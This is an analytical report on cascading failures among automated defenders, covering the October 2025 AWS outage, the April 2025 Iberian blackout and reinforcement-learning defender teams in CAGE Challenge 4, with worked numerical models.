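An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 20,000 servers need leases and the manager can process 1,000 attempts a minute, in order of arrival. The job would take 20 minutes if attempts did not expire, but each expires after five. In the first five minutes the manager sets up 5,000 leases. The other 15,000 attempts then expire, and 15,000 new attempts join the queue behind them. If the manager does not discard expired attempts, the queue now holds 30,000, and the manager spends the next 15 minutes on attempts that can no longer succeed. By the time it reaches the new ones, they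 have expired too. The queue grows by 10,000 every five minutes, and no server gets a lease after the fifth minute.

Emptying the queue and admitting fewer attempts at a time helps, while waiting or retrying faster does not. If engineers admit 4,000 attempts at a time, the manager finishes each batch in four minutes, before any of them expires.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AWS, simulated a similar collapse in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. The simulated server can handle an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds tries again, up to three times. When the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, the queue filled, and it was still full 600 seconds after the load had returned to 9.5. With about 100 requests in the queue, a new one waits roughly ten seconds,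 so the client reaches its nine-second limit and sends the request again. When the researchers reduced incoming requests to 8 a second, the server recovered quickly.

Researchers call such a failure metastable, meaning that it persists after its original cause has gone. Aleksey Charapko, who studies these failures at the University of New Hampshire, compared them to a cereal box that tips over with a small knock but takes much more effort to stand up again. In *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (Payette, 2025), he suspected that the AWS outage was at least partly metastable. Amazon's account supports this for the server manager, which began to recover almost two hours after DynamoDB was back. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), an earlier survey classed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade as metastable, and found that retries helped to sustain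 more than half of all the incidents it studied.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to loops of components that each settle down when left alone but disturb one another when connected. In a retry storm, the client settles down by resending requests, which overloads the server. The server settles down by working through its queue, but if it spends its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, the client's other requests go unanswered and the client resends those too. On this view, the order of a system's work matters as much as the amount. The system can recover without rejecting requests if the server handles original requests before repeats, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt.

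Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for the collapse and tried several remedies before one worked. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts cleared those machines' queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every physical server in the region had a lease again.

The backlog then spread to Network Manager, the program that delivers the network configuration each new virtual server needs before it can communicate. Hours of delayed configurations reached it at once. By 6:21 a.m. deliveries were running late, so AWS could start new virtual servers but could not promptly connect them to the network. Delivery times returned to normal at 10:36 a.m.

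### Health checks that removed working servers

Those late deliveries caused the third failure, in Network Load Balancer, which AWS provides to customers and uses in its own products. From 5:30 a.m., the separate system that runs health checks on the load balancer's machines was bringing new virtual servers into service before their network configurations had fully arrived. Some checks therefore failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. Results alternated between failing and passing, and the system removed a machine's address from DNS after a failure and restored it after the next pass.

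The alternation also gave the health-checking system more work, which slowed it down, and the late checks triggered automatic failover, which stops DNS from sending traffic to an entire availability zone. Failover is designed for the loss of a whole zone, but here it took working capacity out of service, and customers' connections failed where the remaining zones could not carry an application's whole load.

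There were therefore two nested loops. In the inner loop, individual machines kept going in and out of service because their configurations were late. In the outer loop, the checks that governed the machines also became late, and whole zones went out of service. AWS does not say how many machines the checks removed, how long a cycle lasted, or why a server's results alternated, when one might expect it to fail every check until its configuration arrived.

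Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a more fully explained case from a large commercial gaming platform. A cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that some failed to send their signals, and the manager put those to sleep too. Servers went to sleep almost at once but took time to wake, so the remaining servers had even more work and missed more signals. When the replacements woke, they were overloaded in turn because the old servers were asleep. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after all the crashed ones had recovered.

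Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose changing the order of the two commands, so that the manager first wakes a replacement and then waits before putting the silent server to sleep. The wait must be longer than the time a replacement needs to wake plus the time the manager allows for a missing signal. They prove that this stops the oscillation in a simplified model, in which servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. Amazon's health checkers had a similar weakness, because they could withdraw capacity much faster than the region could supply working replacements. The drawback of waiting is that a server that really has failed stays on the active list for longer.

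Other repair programs acted on the same false alarms. From 7:04 a.m., they responded to failed health checks by terminating virtual servers belonging to Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. Lambda would normally have replaced the servers, but EC2 was still having trouble starting new ones, so parts of Lambda ran short of capacity. Its engineers had to hold back less urgent work until late morning.

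Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, had suffered a similar failure without any false alarm. When credentials on its machines expired, an automatic process tried to replace the machines. The replacements could not start, and the process left the affected databases marked as being modified and unable to answer queries. Some did not return until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the time AWS gave for the end of the main event. In both services, a program gave up a machine on the assumption that it could get another, but trouble elsewhere in the region prevented this.

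AWS's monitoring detected the health-check problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover for the load balancers, which brought the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. For those four and a half hours, the region's load balancers were safer with automatic failover off, although a person would have had to respond if a zone had really failed.

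### What Amazon changed

Amazon had already used the same kind of remedy for DNS, switching off the Planner and Enactors in every region by 5:38 a.m. Engineers did not yet know exactly how the failure had happened, but they knew it could happen in any region. Switching the programs off was fairly safe because DNS keeps returning the last installed addresses when no new plan arrives. Amazon could not add capacity this way for a while, but it prepares capacity weeks or months ahead. Few defenders can stop with so little harm; a Patriot battery that stops acting, for example, leaves whatever it protects open to attack.

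AWS announced that it would correct the timing error and add protections against installing wrong plans before switching the programs back on. According to Howard, engineers had fixed and validated the code by 22 October, and the automation was running again in all regions by 28 October. AWS also announced three changes for the later failures:

- a new set of tests for the server manager's recovery procedure;
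- limits on incoming work in EC2's data-delivery systems that tighten as the queue grows;
- a "velocity control" on each load balancer, which caps how much capacity it can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

The limits on incoming work address congestive collapse by automating what engineers did by hand at 4:14 a.m. The cap on removals is also useful, since it works even when nobody has foreseen why the checks are wrong. As AWS describes it, however, the cap applies to a single load balancer. If a thousand load balancers shared a false reading, each could stay within its cap while together they removed a large amount of capacity. An action budget for the whole team would close that gap.

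Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025), a blog post on reliability, points out that the cap adds more automation. It argues that automatic repair eliminates common failures but introduces rarer and sometimes much worse ones. It concludes that, in addition to using health checks and caps, Amazon should invest in manual controls, such as the switch that ended the third failure, and in people who know when to use them.

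After the outage, Amazon's engineers built a formal model of the DNS system, a mathematical description that a computer can search for forbidden states. They found that the original design had been correct and that small later changes had introduced the timing error, so a model made at the design stage would not have caught it. The engineers used Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the model with the code that was running during the outage. It found the differences that mattered, along with others that were only simplifications in the model. If such comparisons become easy enough to repeat after every change, they could help with any team of defenders whose rules someone can write down exactly, but they would help less with LLM agents, whose rules are not written down that way.

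Howard also described longer-term plans to divide DynamoDB into separate units, each with its own DNS management, so that one bad change could not affect a whole region. Another idea was to send routine changes through a slow channel and reserve a fast one for emergencies. With fewer DNS plans in circulation, the slow Enactor would not have fallen so far behind, and Howard thought the error would never have surfaced. But a channel used only in emergencies might fail when needed, whereas the present one is in constant use.

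### Did redundancy cause the outage?

Amazon ran three Enactors only for safety, since one could do all the work. With just one, no other Enactor could have installed plan 110 during the clean-up for plan 145. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) extends this argument to the rest of the system. The spare Enactors protected against the loss of a zone, the lock made their behaviour easier to understand, and the clean-up kept Route 53 from filling up. The all-or-nothing changes prevented half-finished updates, and the rollback record allowed a quick return to an earlier plan. Each was a sensible safety measure, but the outage could not have happened without all or nearly all of them.

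The other reading is that redundancy only exposed a programming error. Amazon found no fault when it modelled the original design, which also had several Enactors. In Younas's reconstruction, two Enactors work safely together once each can finish the critical steps without interruption. Amazon fixed the code and switched the system back on, and neither of its accounts mentions reducing the number of Enactors. With a single Enactor, a failure in its zone would also have prevented changes to DynamoDB's records when they were most needed.

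For the DNS failure, the second reading is the better guide to what to repair. Removing either the error or the spare Enactors would have prevented the outage, but only removing the error keeps the protection against losing a zone. Still, redundancy made the error harmful, because the same code would have worked indefinitely with one Enactor. Adding members also makes such errors harder to find. If an Enactor's job has three steps, one Enactor can carry them out in only one order, but the steps of two can interleave in 20 orders and those of three in 1,680, before counting repeated rounds or the Planner's actions.

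The programming error explains much less about the rest of the outage. AWS reports no comparable mistake in the server manager or the health checkers, which followed their ordinary rules under conditions nobody had prepared them for. The empty DNS record triggered those later failures, but any other loss of DynamoDB long enough for the leases to expire would probably have done the same.

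## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: protective devices that spread a failure

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity, leaving more than 50 million people without power, some for as long as 16 hours. In the half minute before the blackout, power plants across Spain had disconnected themselves from the grid one after another as the voltage rose. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the European association of grid operators, calls it the first blackout on continental Europe's shared grid to happen through a chain of disconnections and rising voltage.

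ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, with leaders from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not reach. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026.

### Why separate plants form a team

Power plants have protective relays, which measure voltage and open a switch if it leaves a set range, because too high a voltage can damage a plant's equipment. A relay often acts only after a delay, so that a brief spike doesn't trigger it. It acts without anyone's approval, which makes it a very simple autonomous defensive agent.

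The relays do not communicate, and many belong to competing companies. They still form a team, because a plant that disconnects changes the voltage that the other relays measure. The direction of the change depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little electricity, so the voltage on a lightly loaded grid tends to rise unless plants absorb the excess. When one of those plants disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage rises at neighbouring plants.

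Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, lists this fixed proportion among the causes of the blackout. According to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability.

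### From normal operation to blackout in 90 seconds

Late that morning Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW, and a lot of solar power was coming from the south-west. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report, describes two periods when power and voltage oscillated. The first began at 12:03, and the panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain. The second, at 12:19, was a slower, familiar kind of oscillation between distant parts of the European grid.

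Operators in Spain and France cut exports and reconnected lines, and the swings died down. But the lines now carried less power, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. Staff switch these reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Both measures were reasonable responses to the immediate problem, but they left the grid more exposed to high voltage.

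At 12:32 the voltage on the main network, nominally 400 kilovolts (kV), was still below 420 kV. The times and amounts below for what followed come from the panel, except the time of the final collapse, which comes from the trade publication Digital Substation.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking wind and solar plants with it | 355 MW |
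| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |
| 12:33:29 | Blackout | |

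The three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 MW in 21 seconds. With the earlier reductions, the loss was just over 2,500 MW, roughly a tenth of Spain's consumption at the time. Another 208 MW of local wind and solar power ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons, and demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels had switched off automatically.

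*Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report, shows that existing rules were poorly suited to such a fast event. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but European incident rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so no violation occurred under those rules.

Both countries also had an automatic defence that disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means that too few plants are running. Power Magazine reports that this defence worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the danger came from high voltage. Disconnecting customers may even have raised the voltage further, since their equipment also absorbs reactive power, and ENTSO-E lists the loss of that absorption among the late steps of the cascade. Meanwhile, the direct-current link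 was set to carry a constant amount of power, so it kept exporting to France while Spain was running short.

Amazon's engineers had hours to try remedies for their congestive collapse, but the Spanish operators did not have time to connect the shunt reactors they still had available.

### Thresholds, steps and the length of a cascade

A small model shows why some disturbances stop after one disconnection and others do not. Four plants disconnect at voltages of 110, 112, 114 and 116 respectively, where 100 is normal. A disturbance raises the voltage to 110, and each disconnection raises it by a further fixed amount.

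| Plants already disconnected | Next threshold | Voltage if each adds 2.5 | Voltage if each adds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 112 | 112.5 | 111.5 (stops here) |
| 2 | 114 | 115 | |
| 3 | 116 | 117.5 | |

With steps of 2.5, the voltage reaches every threshold in turn and all four plants disconnect. With steps of 1.5, the first disconnection leaves the voltage half a point short of the second threshold, and the other three plants stay on. The thresholds and the disturbance are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether a step is larger or smaller than the gap between thresholds, which is 2.

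A step smaller than the gap gives only limited protection, because the disturbance may overshoot the first threshold. If the gap is *d*, the step *s* and the overshoot *x*, each disconnection uses up *d* − *s* of the overshoot. The number of plants that disconnect is 1 plus the whole part of *x* / (*d* − *s*), up to the total number of plants. With steps of 1.5, a disturbance to 111 disconnects three plants and one to 111.5 disconnects all four. With steps of 1.9, a disturbance to 110.3 is enough to disconnect all four. As the step approaches the gap, the difference between a disturbance that disconnects one plant and one that disconnects them all becomes too small for an operator to notice.

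Testing plants one at a time shows the voltage at which each disconnects, but not how much the voltage rises after each disconnection, which depends on the grid and changes with the hour. Plants that adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes can counteract each rise and make the next one smaller. On 28 April few Spanish plants did this effectively, and the manually operated reactors were too slow. Plants with the same relays could have stayed connected through a similar disturbance on a day when the grid could absorb more reactive power. The panel found in simulations that larger reserves of this capacity could have prevented the cascade.

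The model simplifies the real grid, where voltage differs from place to place, delays matter as well as thresholds, and losing a large plant changes the voltage more than losing a small one.

### Correct and premature disconnections

Spanish rules required plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The same rules allowed the grid to reach 435 kV at times, whereas the usual European ceiling is 420 kV. Some plants were therefore allowed to disconnect at the grid's highest permitted voltage, and the others had a margin of 5 kV. Under the European ceiling, the margins would have been 15 and 20 kV.

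Many relays were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Power Magazine reports that some acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a short spike pass. Digital Substation adds that some measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid, where it can differ. This may help explain the first disconnection, near Granada. According to Modern Power Systems, the main network there was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European range. Either the voltage was higher on the plants' side of the transformer or the protection was set too low for the grid's needs.

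According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel counted at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. Nobody knows how many disconnections were correct overall, because the panel could not establish the cause of most of them. Several owners told the panel they had no fault records, pv magazine reports, and local network companies had no production data for plants below 1 MW.

Even good records may not show whether high voltage caused a plant to disconnect or resulted from the disconnection. Modern Power Systems puts the voltage at the first Badajoz disconnection at 435.4 kV, but that figure may already include the effect of the disconnection because of how the instruments calculate and time their readings.

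The model also shows that premature disconnections can cause a correct one, which makes the disconnections harder to sort. Suppose the rules require all four plants to stay connected until the voltage reaches 116. With steps of 2.5, the first three leave too early and the fourth leaves at 117.5, in full compliance. The fourth plant's log shows no violation, yet it would have stayed connected if the others had obeyed the rules.

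If the first three thresholds were also set to 116, no plant would disconnect in a disturbance that reached 110, but all four would disconnect at once in one that reached 116. Uniform settings replace frequent small losses with rare large ones, unless something also keeps the voltage well below the common threshold. The panel therefore recommended correct relay settings along with measures to control voltage: a 420 kV ceiling, automatic switching of reactors, and plants that respond to voltage.

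An earlier warning came in July 2021, when a wildfire led to a brief separation of Spain and Portugal from the European grid and about 3,800 MW of small and medium plants there disconnected themselves, according to New Power's *Wild fire caused European 'grid split' event in July*. Britain already had a long-running programme to persuade owners to change the settings that cause such disconnections. The panel now recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in ordinary operation, when a bad setting means losing only one plant's output and there is time to correct it.

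### The dispute over blame

The panel declined to assign liability, which it left to national authorities. The parties have not been so reticent.

Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, says it had enough plants running but some of them failed to control voltage as the rules required. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked properly, but that such fixed equipment cannot make up for plants that do not respond. When the energy regulator, the CNMC, opened a case against it, Red Eléctrica (2026) said it had acted correctly throughout, asked the CNMC to drop the case, and accused the CNMC of a conflict of interest.

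According to Enlit, the Spanish government's committee of inquiry assigned blame more widely, citing insufficient capacity to control voltage, swings that made the grid hard to stabilise, and "apparently improper" disconnections of plants. It ruled out a cyberattack. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) write that the government also denies that reliance on renewable energy exposed the country to a blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, concludes that the cause was neither too much renewable energy nor a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

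The nuclear industry's lobby group, Foro Nuclear, says the regulator's cases against owners of nuclear plants have nothing to do with the blackout, according to Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*. Conventional plants had to match their reactive power target at least 75 per cent of the time, and the panel found that some did not. But generators can also point to its findings that the rules did not specify how quickly a plant should respond to a change in voltage, and that a plant faced no penalty for missing its target. EPRI describes a grid with persistent overvoltage and frequent disconnections, and treats disconnections in steady operation as symptoms of a wider failure to control voltage.

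The regulator, the CNMC, has opened cases against both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and companies that run power plants. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reported 19 cases against energy plants in April, alongside the one against Red Eléctrica. The total later reached 56, of which three allege very serious offences, one by Red Eléctrica and two by companies that run nuclear plants. Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* notes that the CNMC insists opening a case does not in itself attribute the cause of the blackout. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the CNMC was preparing its first fines, for minor infringements that carry a maximum fine of €600,000. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's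 until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

The simulations with larger reserves make weak voltage control the best-supported cause. They don't show who should have provided stronger control, since Red Eléctrica decides which plants it needs and the plants have to deliver. Premature disconnections made the cascade easier to start, but even perfectly set relays would have had little or no margin.

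### How far the comparison with cyber defenders goes

Like the relays, many cyber defenders follow a local rule, act within seconds or less, and change something that other defenders depend on. In a data centre, that may be spare capacity. With the ten servers at 92 per cent of capacity, removing one raises the load on the rest to 102 per cent, removing a second raises it to 115, and removing a third raises it to 131. Each removal raises the load by more than the last, and health checkers with identical settings have no gaps between their thresholds. The reasoning about the four plants suggests that this combination is close to the worst possible.

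Based on the model, a security team could isolate one server in a test network, measure how much the other defenders' readings change, and compare that with the change that would trigger them to act. The result would hold only for the conditions tested, since isolating a login server at nine in the morning has a larger effect than isolating a printer at night.

The comparison weakens beyond that. A relay acts on a fixed threshold that an inspector can look up, but a defender that runs on a language model has no such threshold. It may isolate a server after one alert and leave it alone after a similar alert with different wording, and retraining can change its behaviour again. Engineers also know the physics of a grid well enough to simulate the blackout with more inertia or larger reserves, but no comparable equations describe how one agent's action changes another's judgement. In error cascades,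 LLM agents pass on false statements, which have no measurable quantity like voltage to compare with a threshold.

Finally, security agents face deliberate attacks, while the disturbance in Spain was unintentional. An attacker could look for the defender whose action would shift the most load onto others, and trigger it with a harmless file that matches its rule. Wide average gaps between thresholds give little protection against an attacker who can choose which defender to trigger. Delay is also more dangerous when there is an attacker. A power plant that waits out a two-second voltage spike risks some damage to its equipment, while a security agent that waits two minutes before isolating an infected server gives the intruder two minutes to reach the next one.

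## CAGE Challenge 4: teams of learning defenders on a simulated network

Reinforcement learning agents learn their own rules by trial and error, unlike power-plant relays and Amazon's repair programs, which follow rules that people wrote and can read. In a team, each agent learns while its teammates are still changing their own rules. The usual public test of such teams is CAGE Challenge 4, a competition to defend a simulated military network. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, released the simulation in February 2024 and closed the competition in May. CAGE 2, from the same series, had only one defending ("blue") agent.

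### The network and the rules

The simulated base coordinates drone patrols. It has a headquarters with three zones, two deployed networks with two zones each, and a contractor's network that controls the drones. Four blue agents each defend one zone of the deployed networks, and a fifth defends all of headquarters. No blue agent defends the contractor's network, where the attackers always keep a foothold. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines. These numbers change with every 500-step episode, so an agent cannot rely on memorising one layout.

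Every machine also has a green agent, which simulates an ordinary user. Green agents work locally or connect to services, sometimes in another zone. About 1 per cent of these actions set off a false alert, and occasionally a green agent opens a phishing email that lets a red agent in. Each zone can hold one red agent, which looks for machines, exploits their services, gains administrator rights and then disrupts users' work. In the official scoring, the red agents follow a script with some random choices.

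| Blue action | Steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | automatic | Reports suspicious processes and connections |
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malware on one machine |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert if a red agent touches it |
| Remove | 3 | Stops processes that monitoring has flagged |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a machine to a known good state, but makes it unusable meanwhile |
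| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens the firewall between the agent's zone and another |

An agent performs one action at a time and cannot cancel it. A red agent needs only four steps to exploit a machine, so it can break into one while the local defender is restoring another. The headquarters agent has the most to cover, with up to 48 machines and three red agents.

For each machine in its area, an agent sees only whether monitoring has just detected a malicious process or a malicious connection. It also receives the mission phase, its current firewall settings and the settings the phase calls for. The other four agents can each send it 8 bits per step, and competitors decide what the bits mean.

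An episode has a planning phase followed by two mission phases, in each of which one deployed network carries out a mission. The team's score starts at zero and can only fall. The team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, when they reach a compromised service, and when a red agent disrupts a machine. A blue agent can therefore lose points for its own team by restoring a machine that somebody needs. During network A's mission, its operational zone should be cut off from every other network, and the team loses 10 points instead of the usual 1 each time a user there cannot work.

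The zones do not overlap, so two blue agents cannot fight over one machine as the two agents in the web shop did over server 7. They still affect each other, because an infection one agent misses can spread to another's zone, and because the agent at either end of a connection can block it. The simulator gives every agent the list of connections allowed in each phase, so the team has less to coordinate.

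### The team as a mathematical model

Researchers describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has the following parts:

- a number of agents *n*, here five;
- a set of states *S*, where a state *s* covers every infection, user and firewall, and the time each current action still has to run;
- a set of actions *A*ᵢ for each agent *i*, with the agents' simultaneous choices forming a joint action *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*₅);
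- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that joint action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, which includes whatever the red and green agents do;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), which gives one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) that gives the probability of each combination of observations;
- a starting distribution over states and a length, here 500 steps.

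"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole state, and "decentralised" means that each agent chooses its action from its own history of observations. A policy πᵢ is agent *i*'s rule for turning that history into an action. The aim is to find five policies that together maximise the expected sum of *R* over the episode. Finding the best five is infeasible for a network of this size, so researchers train agents and accept good policies that may not be optimal.

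### Why a team is harder to train than one agent

Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li (2023), in *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn. Suppose an agent can block traffic from headquarters, which loses the team 3 points a step in failed connections, and an infection from headquarters would lose it 30. While the headquarters agent is untrained, the chance of an infection is 20 per cent a step, so blocking prevents an average loss of 6 points a step and is worthwhile. Once the headquarters agent has learned to clean up, the chance falls to 5 per cent and blocking prevents an average loss of only 1.5 points. The first agent has learned to block traffic that it should now let through, even though nothing in its own zone has changed.

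The shared reward adds a problem called credit assignment. If one agent needlessly restores a healthy machine while another stops an intruder, both receive the same high reward, and the first may learn to restore machines needlessly. Averaging over many attempts helps, but slowly. If the teammates' results have a standard deviation of 10 points, an agent needs about 400 attempts to reduce the noise in its average to half a point, at which level a one-point effect would begin to stand out.

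Agents also cannot see what their teammates are doing. When the team loses points because the headquarters agent is restoring a server, the other agents see only the loss. The availability agent had the same problem with server 7, where it could not tell a repair from a breakdown.

### Training separately or together

The simplest method is independent learning, in which each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. It places no limit on team size, but it doesn't address the way the environment shifts as the teammates learn. The main alternative is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a central program uses information from all the agents to improve their policies. Once deployed, each agent acts separately on what it can see.

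A popular version, QMIX, has each agent estimate the value of its own actions and combines these estimates into one for the team. QMIX requires that the team estimate never fall when one agent's estimate rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-rated action, and together these choices will also have the highest team estimate.

That convenience has a drawback for defenders. Suppose two agents each look after one of a pair of mirrored servers. Restoring either server alone gains a point, but restoring both at once loses ten because customers have nothing to connect to. Whether restoring is good for one agent depends on the other's choice, and no combination that obeys QMIX's constraint can fit all these outcomes. Training may still settle on a fixed division of labour, with one agent restoring and the other holding back, but without an accurate estimate of the penalty for the outage.

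Wiebe and colleagues compared QMIX with independent learning on a simulated network of nine machines. Two agents each defended one subnet, a separate part of the network, against attackers that spied, altered files or denied service. They trained each kind of team five times, for two million steps, with and without the ability to set up decoys. Scores nearer zero are better.

| Attacker's aim | Independent learning | QMIX | Hand-written rules |
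|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | −26.2 | −23.0 | −66.0 |
| Altering files | −24.4 | −16.8 | −33.0 |
| Denying service | −15.9 | −17.5 | −23.1 |
| Spying, with decoys | −19.8 | −25.1 | −67.6 |
| Altering files, with decoys | −18.2 | −16.8 | −31.9 |
| Denying service, with decoys | −14.5 | −11.6 | −21.4 |

Both methods beat the hand-written rules, although those rules used precise information about infections that the learning agents lacked. QMIX did better than independent learning in four of the six tests, but most of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Wiebe and colleagues offer a good explanation for the similar results, which is that their game does not require explicit coordination and agents in separate subnets have little effect on each other. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about teams whose members interfere with each other.

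### Hand-written rules against learned teams

*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025), written by organisers and entrants, presents CAGE Challenge 4 as a test of whether teams of learning agents could defend large networks. The leaderboard ranked 14 entries by their average score over 100 episodes. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) compares the leaderboard with later results.

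| Team | Average score | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2024 | −113.81 | Hand-written rules, at least in part |
| Second place, 2024 | −118.46 | Hand-written rules, at least in part |
| H-MARL Expert, after the contest | −129.53 | An expert's rule picks among learned skills |
| H-MARL Meta, after the contest | −181.62 | A learned manager picks among learned skills |
| KEEP, fifth place, 2024 | −193.68 | Five agents that learned independently |
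| No defence | −6,592.68 | |

The description of the top two entries is an inference. King, Bowman and Huang, who built KEEP, call it the best entry that did not rely on heuristics, meaning hand-written rules (*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2025), so the four entries above it must have relied on them. None of those four teams released its code, so outsiders cannot check how their entries worked.

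One public detail of the winning entry is that it remembered alerts, which the simulator reports only at the step when they occur. It kept a flag on each machine until it had removed the intruder or restored the machine. Such flags are useful but inaccurate. When Rice and colleagues kept a similar record alongside a supervised version of KEEP, flagged machines had an intruder only 28.5 per cent of the time, and the flags missed nearly half of the infections.

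According to King and colleagues, the organisers concluded that most learning teams did badly because they could not adapt to a network that changed in every episode. KEEP coped better because it treats the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. Adding a machine just adds a point to the graph, whereas an agent that expects a fixed list of machines would need retraining. The KEEP agent with the largest area learned to spend more time analysing machines, while the other four learned to concentrate on enforcing the firewall policy.

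In 2024, hand-written rules beat learned teams. H-MARL Expert, which combines the two, has since come close, and its 52-point lead over H-MARL Meta suggests that the expert's rule matters a good deal. Small differences on the leaderboard are much less informative. KEEP chooses partly at random, and Rice and colleagues estimate that its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points. If the leading entries vary as much, luck could explain the 4.65 points between first and second place, but not the 80 points between the winner and KEEP.

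### Wasted work and disrupted users

Rice and colleagues recorded what KEEP's agents did and which machines held intruders. In an average episode the agents restored machines 77 times, but only 45.6 per cent of these restorations were on machines that held an intruder. The other 42 or so each put a healthy machine out of use for five steps. The agents also carried out 103 removals, of which at most 24.1 per cent were correct. A mistaken removal does less harm to users than a mistaken restoration, but it occupies the agent for three steps.

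The agents chose which machines to restore better than chance would, since intruders were present on only 18.9 per cent of the machines they could restore. Restoring on suspicion can be sensible under these rules, because the team usually loses one point when a user cannot work but can lose ten for a disruption during a mission. But the owner of a live network might weigh 42 needless interruptions differently.

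The simulator also deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the official tables. These deductions account for 41 per cent of KEEP's lost points. H-MARL Expert orders about half as many restorations, which accounts for 40 points of its 51-point lead over KEEP in Rice and colleagues' tests. The leaderboard could therefore mislead readers into thinking that H-MARL Expert kept the network much safer.

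Rice and colleagues also found a coordination failure they had not been looking for. They had written a supervisor program that had exact information about which machines held intruders and could order any agent to restore one. But the simulator discards an order to a busy agent without reporting an error, and still applies the penalty for the restoration. The supervisor did not check whether an agent was busy, and after each order it left that agent alone for at least 32 steps, as if the agent had carried it out.

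Against a more aggressive attacker, only 60.5 per cent of the supervisor's orders to KEEP's agents and 35.8 per cent of its orders to H-MARL's agents took effect. When the researchers made the supervisor wait until an agent was free, about 99 per cent of orders took effect, and the average score rose by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL. Against the standard attacker, H-MARL scored 24 points lower with the supervisor that did not wait than with no supervisor, mainly because of the charges.

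This was miscoordination, and a one-bit "busy" signal would have solved it. The supervisor and the agents would each have passed a separate test, because the supervisor always named an infected machine and the agents always finished what they had started.

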